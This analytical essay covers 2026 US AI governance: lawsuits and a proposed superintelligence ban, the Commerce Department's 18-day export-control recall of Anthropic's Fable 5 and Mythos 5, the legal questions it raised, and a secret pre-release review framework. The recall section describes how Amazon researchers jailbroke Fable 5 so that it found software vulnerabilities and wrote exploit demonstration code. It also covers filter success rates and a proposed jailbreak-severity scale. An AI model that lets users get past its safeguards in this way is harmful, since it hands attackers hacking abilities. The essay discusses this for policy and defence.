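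Such statements help show that the companies knew of the danger, which can matter a great deal in a nuisance case. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld liability for paint makers that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. In that case, though, lead paint had already poisoned children. Amodei's estimate is about AI as a whole, not the next Claude model, and companies list remote dangers in securities filings partly to avoid being sued for leaving them out. The warnings are much better evidence that the companies foresaw a catastrophe than that their next models would cause one. Using the warnings in court may also discourage executives from talking about the risks.

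Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property in order to sue under section 17200. The plaintiff groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss from a doctors' association, so these groups can probably meet the requirement.

State officials can usually meet that requirement more easily. In September Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and in November the request was still pending, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, asking a court to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

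The harder problem is whether a court should decide such a question. OpenAI argued in an earlier Hawaii case that AI regulation is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an article by the plaintiff. Mondaq's *Lawsuits Against Web Scraping To Train AI* reports that a federal judge in another suit objected to arguments comparing AI's risks with those of nuclear weapons, because he or she considered them policy grievances unsuited to federal courts. The judge was partly criticizing a rambling complaint of nearly 200 pages, and the criticism does not bind a California court. But California judges can also decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to regulate a complex industry.

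Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, replies in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* that the plaintiffs are only asking the court to apply existing law. This is convincing for the break-ins, since a judge could order a company to isolate its tests properly and check whether it had. But a freeze would require the judge to define "more capable" and then supervise five companies indefinitely, while every other developer carried on. The plaintiffs seem more likely to win a narrow order than the freeze they want.

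### A limit that comes before the measurement

A law against building superintelligence has to apply before anyone has built it, but developers can measure a model's abilities only after at least some training. The sponsors have already narrowed their definition. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. A lawyer could have argued that models already on sale met that test. By 23 September the sponsors had changed it to a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Two laboratories could still disagree about which domains count and whether to compare the model with an average adult or the best expert.

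Supporters can answer that a regulator need not rely on the definition alone. It can estimate compute from a company's plan before training starts, test the model at intervals during training and stop the run if dangerous abilities appear. That should work if abilities grow gradually, but it would work less well if developers learned to get much more from less compute, or if a finished model became more dangerous when connected to new tools. A low compute threshold reduces the first problem but covers many harmless models.

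### Checking on other countries

Casar acknowledges that some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the moratorium approach "idiocy" in March because he expected China to move faster as a result. An agreement would address this concern only if each country could check that the others were complying.

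Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the site, or records from the chips that the owner could not falsify, to tell the difference. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was still calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections" when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September.

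The bill would make it American policy to seek such agreements. Its supporters can argue that the United States would be more persuasive if it had already stopped, while opponents can answer that the country would have given up its main leverage. Amodei and Hassabis both support a slowdown or pause on the condition that others take part. Trump has rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, so a treaty is unlikely while he is president.

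### What a pause would cost

A pause could delay new medicines and better defences against hackers. Casar says the bill would not stop all AI work and that he is excited about "medical breakthroughs", but some of those may depend on the models it would pause.

Suppose, for illustration, that more capable AI would save a million lives a year, and that a one-year pause would delay all of that benefit. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a pause that lowered its probability by more than one in 8,000 would, on average, save more lives than would be lost to the delay. People who take extinction seriously will therefore accept large losses for a small reduction in risk. Others distrust calculations in which a tiny, unmeasurable probability outweighs everything else.

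A more serious objection for people on both sides is that a pause might not reduce the risk. Chips and training methods would keep improving, so developers could make a larger and more sudden jump in capability when the pause ended. A less careful developer might also take the lead during the pause. Supporters can reply that the bill would not let everyone restart at once, because each company would need a charter and each model an approval. That reply holds only if the new department can tell a controllable model from an uncontrollable one, which researchers would have to work out how to do during the pause.

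## Can a government take a released model off the market?

The bans and licences in these bills would need a new law, and some would also need a new agency. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two models off the market without either. It used a 2018 export law to restrict foreigners' access to the models, and within hours no customer anywhere could use them.

### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing to use in defending computer systems. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through that programme, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

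On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, its main sentence required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was (reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The term covers roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so it included some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

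Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Users in the United States lost access to Fable 5 along with users abroad. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Lutnick sent two more letters that month, on 26 and 30 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the first, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) analyses the second.

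| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | What Commerce could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person or destination | The same | Keep the requirement until it sent another letter |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign staff or Anthropic's foreign staff | No change | Change the list at any time |
| 30 June | Control lifted | Control lifted | Reimpose it if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments |

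The list consisted of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on Wednesday, 1 July.

### Who refused what

Both sides agree that the dispute began with researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to do cybersecurity work that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

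Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computing power. It stood to lose money if Anthropic did, so it was unlikely to raise a false alarm. But it also builds its own models, so it could benefit from a competitor's setback.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's version, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White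 House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Anthropic denied most of this. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It argued that such a finding should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, because every developer's safeguards have similar gaps. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and wanted Fable 5 taken down within 90 minutes. The source said Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was at a wellness retreat that day.

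These accounts may differ less than they seem to. A company that has 90 minutes to withdraw its main new product will probably ask to see the evidence first, and an official who thinks the danger is urgent may take that as a refusal. Outsiders can't check whether this happened because, as speechmap notes in *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, there is no public record of what the government demanded or what Anthropic offered. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military use of its models, so some observers suspected retaliation.

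### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the demonstration code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

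If that is right, the order kept almost nothing from a foreign spy, who could have done the same work with a downloaded copy of Kimi. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted this result. Its first statement also understated the finding, mentioning only "minor vulnerabilities" and not the exploit code. But the weaker models are publicly available, so anyone with Amazon's report could check the comparison. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

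Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had used the workaround to reach the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, which would be far more serious than the examples in Amazon's report. They published no evidence. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability specific to Mythos and that no one had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful tasks at once. Anthropic has the better case on the public evidence, though the government may have had secret evidence.

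CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, tested the safeguards from before and after the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". This is odd because the department had just treated the original set as inadequate, but strong safeguards can still have a serious weakness. The only source for the quotation is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

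Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't cover other jailbreaks. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a user who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the answers that still get through are too vague to help an attacker. Its monitoring might also catch someone who kept trying.

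The filter also blocks more harmless requests during coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. So if the company's comparison is correct, the fix inconvenienced programmers but barely limited what attackers could do.

The trouble arose partly because developers and officials had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic is now drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique would score low on what it adds, but it might score higher on how little effort it needs, because Anthropic's own description suggests that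 it took little skill. A system like this would have given the two sides more definite criteria to argue about in June, although the companies drafting it also sell the models whose jailbreaks it would rate.

### The terms of the return

Lutnick's 30 June letter listed three commitments by Anthropic. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list was more specific. The company promised designated agencies early access to important new models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them. It would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and provide people and compute for joint research. It also said it would work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

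Some of this continued work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. But the company now had reason to fear another shutdown if officials decided it had broken its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for that decision and offered no hearing or appeal. Competitors had made no such promises. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

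### What customers lost

The order stopped some customers' work immediately. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its development process around Fable 5, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. The British government's AI Security Institute lost access to the models partway through testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

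Most contracts for AI services did not provide for a government-ordered shutdown. A customer can often claim a credit for a short technical failure and end the contract after a very long one, but Spencer Fane notes that the 18-day shutdown fell between the two. Its lawyers advise customers to write government shutdowns into their contracts and to keep a second model ready. This is sensible, but keeping a second model ready costs money because a company has to test its software on both models and retest it as each one changes.

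Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). That information might let the company obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. American customers would keep their access, but the order might last longer because fewer American businesses would be pressing the government to lift it.

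### A private letter as a legal instrument

Commerce acted through its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS usually controls a technology by publishing a rule that sets out which exports need a licence and for which destinations. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that a particular export now requires a licence, effective immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. It had never used one to cut off all foreigners.

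BIS can send such a letter only if a statute or regulation gives it power over the export. Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines in detail.

Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by informing a person that a licence is required. A frontier model is plausibly an emerging technology. But before Commerce controls a technology, the section requires several agencies to identify it together and the public to have a chance to comment.

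On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), contained twelve questions. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, testified in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. He was explaining how BIS issues "is informed" letters, and he may be right about those, but his explanation does not cover how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came to be identified as emerging technologies.

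The other provision was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS enforces. It applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence agency in one of a few listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support for finding such a risk. But Lutnick did not explain the risk, and he applied the restriction to citizens of every country.

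Commerce could answer that a ban limited to the listed countries would be easy to evade, because a Chinese agency might open an account through a company in Singapore. That is a fair reason to check customers more carefully, but a much weaker one for keeping the models from a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's own office.

### Does an answer "release" the model?

Both provisions apply only if Anthropic exports or transfers something, but a transfer can count as an export without crossing a border. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. An American chip maker may therefore need a licence to show certain designs to an Iranian engineer in California.

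Suppose one of Legion's programmers in Canada asks Fable 5 to find an error in contract software and gets back a few paragraphs. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might say Anthropic has exported: the weights, the answer, and access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but they never left Anthropic's computers. A control on the weights would apply to foreign employees who work with them, but not to the programmer in Canada. Rozenshtein warns that it might keep away some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

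The answer did cross the border. The regulations define technology broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled. If Fable 5 explained how to build one, its answer might require a licence, but a correction to contract software would not. Commerce could argue that it had to block every answer because it did not trust Anthropic's filters to stop the dangerous ones. That argument depends on the disputed facts about the bypass, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter restricted the models rather than particular answers.

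That leaves access, which the order cut off. But in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated the use of software on somebody else's computers as a service, not an export, as long as the customer did not receive the software or the technology behind it. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that a release has to reveal the technology and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. The programmer sees the faults Fable 5 reports in her software but learns nothing about how the model works.

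In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this authority. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

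The government's best argument is probably that access to a model allows distillation, in which a developer collects many of the model's answers and uses them to train another model to imitate it. With enough access, the developer can copy much of what makes the weights valuable. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies do this to its models, so it would struggle to dismiss the danger in court.

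Harvard Law Review replies with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source from the object code, but the regulations do not count giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, every answer from a model should not count as a release just because answers can be used to imitate the model. Distillation also takes a great many answers. It would justify limits on heavy or suspicious use, but answering one question about contract software transfers almost nothing. The fault that led to the order was a jailbreak, which is a different problem from distillation.

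Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the government on other grounds, arguing that if officials believed foreigners could use dangerous abilities, the careful course was to stop access first and debate the technical merits later. This is a good argument for a power to act quickly, but it assumes that access was an export, so it does not show that export law provides that power here.

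The regulations exempt published software, and Harvard Law Review suggests that Fable 5 might qualify. But Anthropic would have struggled to argue that it had published the model while also arguing that its users never received it. Its lawyers could have presented the two arguments as alternatives, but the one about access is much stronger.

Some early legal commentary was more favorable to the government. Rozenshtein called the authority "facially plausible" on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review, writing after the text was available, were more doubtful. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary classification based on technical criteria, which would treat all developers alike. That would address the complaints about secrecy and about singling out one company, but BIS would still have to show that access is an export.

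### The encryption cases

Americans have fought over export licences for software before. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed one. He sued, and during the case President Bill Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules.

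In 1997 a federal district judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, held that those rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Fletcher (1999) wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Under the rules, officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, or delay a decision indefinitely, and no court could review a refusal.

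The June order had similar faults. Lutnick gave no criteria for granting a licence, set no end date, and did not need a judge's approval. If the rule against prior restraint covers access to an AI model, the order was legally hard to defend.

It is much less clear whether the rule does cover it. The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won’t Respect Freedom of Speech* argues that code is speech, that AI models are code, and that the government therefore may not control them. That conclusion is hasty, because Fletcher's opinion was about source code that people read, and she expressly left object code undecided. Weights are more like object code, because nobody can read a list of billions of numbers and learn an idea from it.

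A better argument would start with the model's answers, which people do read, and the users' right to receive them. Commerce would reply that it was regulating the model's capabilities, not any idea. Fletcher rejected a similar reply about encryption, reasoning that speech does not lose its protection because it also has a function. But in Bernstein's case the same few pages of text contained both the idea and the function, whereas a model that breaks into a network as an agent does more than describe how to do it.

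The appeals court's opinion is also a weaker precedent than people who cite it often suggest. The court withdrew it later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the encryption rules within months, and the rehearing never took place. Patel's ruling survives, but a district judge's decision does not bind other courts. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but did not decide whether the licensing rules were valid.

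Even a protected speaker can lose if the danger is great enough. Fletcher cited the test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government had to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would matter a great deal under this test, because it is difficult to call the damage from an answer irreparable if Haiku 4.5 gives the same answer.

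### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the order. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court, had filed confidentially to go public, and needed its best product back quickly. One of its founders, Tom Brown, met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed away to reduce friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz. HSF Kramer concludes that negotiating may work better than suing. That is probably true for a single company, but negotiating leaves the government's legal theory untested for the next company that receives such an order.

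Legion sued instead, on 23 June, in the federal district court in Washington. It told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company that falls behind in AI cannot catch up later. It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, wanted to stop the government from doing the same to a company such as OpenAI.

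The 2018 act made this case hard to win because it exempts Commerce's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies. Legion had to show that officials had exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Arguing that the order was unreasonable or based on too little evidence would not be enough.

Legion dropped *Legion Legaltech v. United States* within a week of the controls ending, as Sawicki (2026) reports in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No judge ruled on any of its claims.

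Other export cases have ended similarly. The D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed a dispute over licences for defence goods because the State Department had by then agreed to decide the applications. The dismissal left open whether a court could review a refusal under the Administrative Procedure Act. Government lawyers also asked the Western District of Texas to dismiss a case about files for 3-D-printed guns after the State Department had stopped regulating the files (*Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, 2023).

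American courts can keep hearing a case after the defendant stops the conduct being challenged if the defendant might resume it. Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, so Legion could have tried to continue its suit. But it had its model back, and a start-up has little reason to spend money establishing a legal principle that would mostly benefit others.

### Questions from Congress

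Congress was then the main place to question the officials in public. Kessler appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. In his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), he asked to raise the bureau's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and did not mention the Anthropic order.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about Jassy's reported warning, which Kessler would not confirm. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When she pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of another part of the department, CAISI. If CAISI did assess the risk before 12 June, its report would be the most useful document in the affair, because it could show whether officials knew how weaker models performed on the same tasks. That was one of the questions the four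 House members had sent to Lutnick.

Kessler also said that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process in Trump's executive order of 2 June. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* had already objected that the June letter was the kind of compulsory approval the executive order disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary review. Kessler's remark makes that objection more persuasive, because companies are less free to decline the review if they can expect an export control for doing so.

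When asked whether the government would publish general rules for evaluating frontier models, Kessler said "I think that's going to happen", according to Swift's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (2026). He called the June order a step towards such standards. Published rules would answer the Cato Institute's complaint that no one could have foreseen the order and that Anthropic, not the government, told the public about it.

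Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu had signed the June letter to Lutnick. Five weeks later they introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

### What a ruling would change

The government can take a model off the market if the company is American and keeps the weights on computers it controls. Anthropic obeyed the government's letter the same day, before any official had shown it written evidence. The same letter would have had no effect on copies of Kimi K2.7, so this power works on the developers that are already the easiest to supervise.

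If a court held that foreign access to a model is an export, BIS could require a licence for almost any American model that runs online. Mayer Brown thinks the same reasoning could also cover cybersecurity tools and other cloud software. If the court held otherwise, BIS would still control weights and perhaps some dangerous answers, but foreigners could keep using the model unless Congress passed a law like the Remote Access Security Act. Officials would also find it harder to get around the FRONTIER Act's limits by citing foreign access.

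A free speech ruling would be harder to undo than a ruling on the meaning of "export", because Congress can amend an export law but cannot override the First Amendment by statute. It might require deadlines and a prompt hearing before a judge for any order of this kind, including one under a new AI law. A court that decided only the meaning of "export" would not have to consider whether Amazon's technique was dangerous. To settle that question, an independent reviewer would have to see Amazon's report and the government's evaluation, and run the same tests on Fable 5 and the weaker models.

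## Does review before release give the public control?

Ten days before the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's two models, President Trump signed an executive order meant to let officials examine such models before customers got them. Finding a fault at that stage does much less damage than recalling the model later, because nobody has built a business on it yet. But a review gives the public control only if officials can act on what they find, under rules that outsiders can read and challenge.

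### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mainly with hacking. Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

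Every step is optional for companies. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early and use it to protect critical infrastructure. The order puts the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, so the public might wait longer than news reports suggest, which usually describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

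Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm the flaws and distribute fixes. The administration launched it in July as Gold Eagle.

The order gives no one the power to block a release. Its licensing clause provides only that the section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence. White House officials cite this clause as proof that companies need no permission, but another clause preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that completed the review would have no guarantee against a later shutdown.

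Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The review in the May draft was probably voluntary, like the signed order's, because the lobbying firm BGR found only two notable changes when it compared the texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The review period fell from 90 days to 30, and Commerce joined the agencies to be consulted. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, however, describes the earlier review as mandatory.

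### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready before government agencies had a framework for reviewing it. In late June, after OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do, two White House offices asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick advised against even that limited launch until other agencies had signed off.

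The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, said only that it had told the government which companies were taking part. According to Quartz (2026), Sam Altman had told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Officials could keep a company out under the arrangement Altman described, but not if they only received a list of participants.

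OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. The company said such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend networks. Altman did not object to the testing. According to TechCentral, he wrote that he just didn't like "the government picking the customers". A reasonable person could support the testing but oppose that, since officials can test a model without choosing its users.

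The two sides also described the danger differently. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI said the model was below its own threshold for critical cyber risk. In tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the code behind Google Chrome, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. Yet OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release, on a test of exploiting software flaws. That result gives the officials' comparison some support.

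CAISI carried out further tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced a general release, and on 9 July all three versions of GPT-5.6 went on sale to the public, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July said the administration had given the release a "green light" and reported no conditions like those Anthropic had accepted a week earlier. A White House official disputed that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide the timing and scope of their releases.

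### Who chooses the first users

Until that summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had decided for themselves who got early access, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. In mid-July, two people told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies and agencies could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reproduces the report. One source said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving access, a role well beyond the clearinghouse's job of finding and fixing software flaws. The White House again replied that it did not approve releases.

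Records that the government described in October support CNBC's sources on the main point. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises an index of documents that the government refused to release. The index lists 28 messages to AI labs, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

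For 13 days the preview was the only way to use GPT-5.6, so clearing its customers meant deciding who could have the model. That holds even if, as the White House could argue, clearing customers for a preview is different from approving a release, and the companies proposed the names from their own customer lists.

The index does not show whether officials turned anyone away. If they accepted every name, the clearance was little more than a formality, but if they removed some, they were deciding which companies had to wait to check their own software for flaws with the new model. The June order included a promise to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models "where appropriate". Nobody outside the process can tell whether any of them were on the lists.

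### Seven unpublished pages

The administration finished its review framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August it briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but it did not plan to publish the text. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called that decision "baffling" (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

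Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), the framework covers closed models, whose weights the company keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define either condition. Various officials carry out the review rather than a single office, so it may be hard to tell who is responsible for a mistake.

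The framework leaves out open-weight models, a strange gap in a review before release because nobody can recall an open model once it is out. Officials may have left them out because they thought Chinese developers would never hand their open models to the NSA, so only American developers would bear the burden. But American open-weight models would then still reach the public unchecked.

During the review, companies are supposed to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit employees' access. Nolan takes this to include the company's own staff. If so, the framework would partly restrain internal use, which most release rules ignore. But officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face breach to early May, during tests of an unreleased model. A review in the last month before launch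 could easily come too late to prevent an incident like that.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that officials may need to keep some parts secret. They ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, and argue that Congress also needs these to write a law.

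Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Arthur Rothrock, whose company Legion had challenged the June order against Anthropic, gave a statement in support. The two sides agreed in September to narrow the request, but on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. The government argued that disclosing the seven-page framework could gravely damage national security.

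Protect Democracy had also asked for the legal basis of the framework and Gold Eagle. The only record the government identified on this was a 24 May draft of the executive order, which included discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and it withheld that too. The government may well be able to run a voluntary programme without a new statute, but it would need a clearer legal basis if it were deciding who could buy a product.

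### Reviews since September

OpenAI submitted its next major model, Astra, for review, and Altman called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He had been much less happy in June. Without the rules or the results, outsiders can't tell whether he had got used to the procedure or it had improved.

Neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the outcome of a review or reveal that one took place. The government's messages about trusted partners show that the review process was still running on 17 September. For models released in the following months, the public depends on what each company chooses to disclose. A developer can therefore launch a model without a review, or after one that went badly, and customers may never find out.

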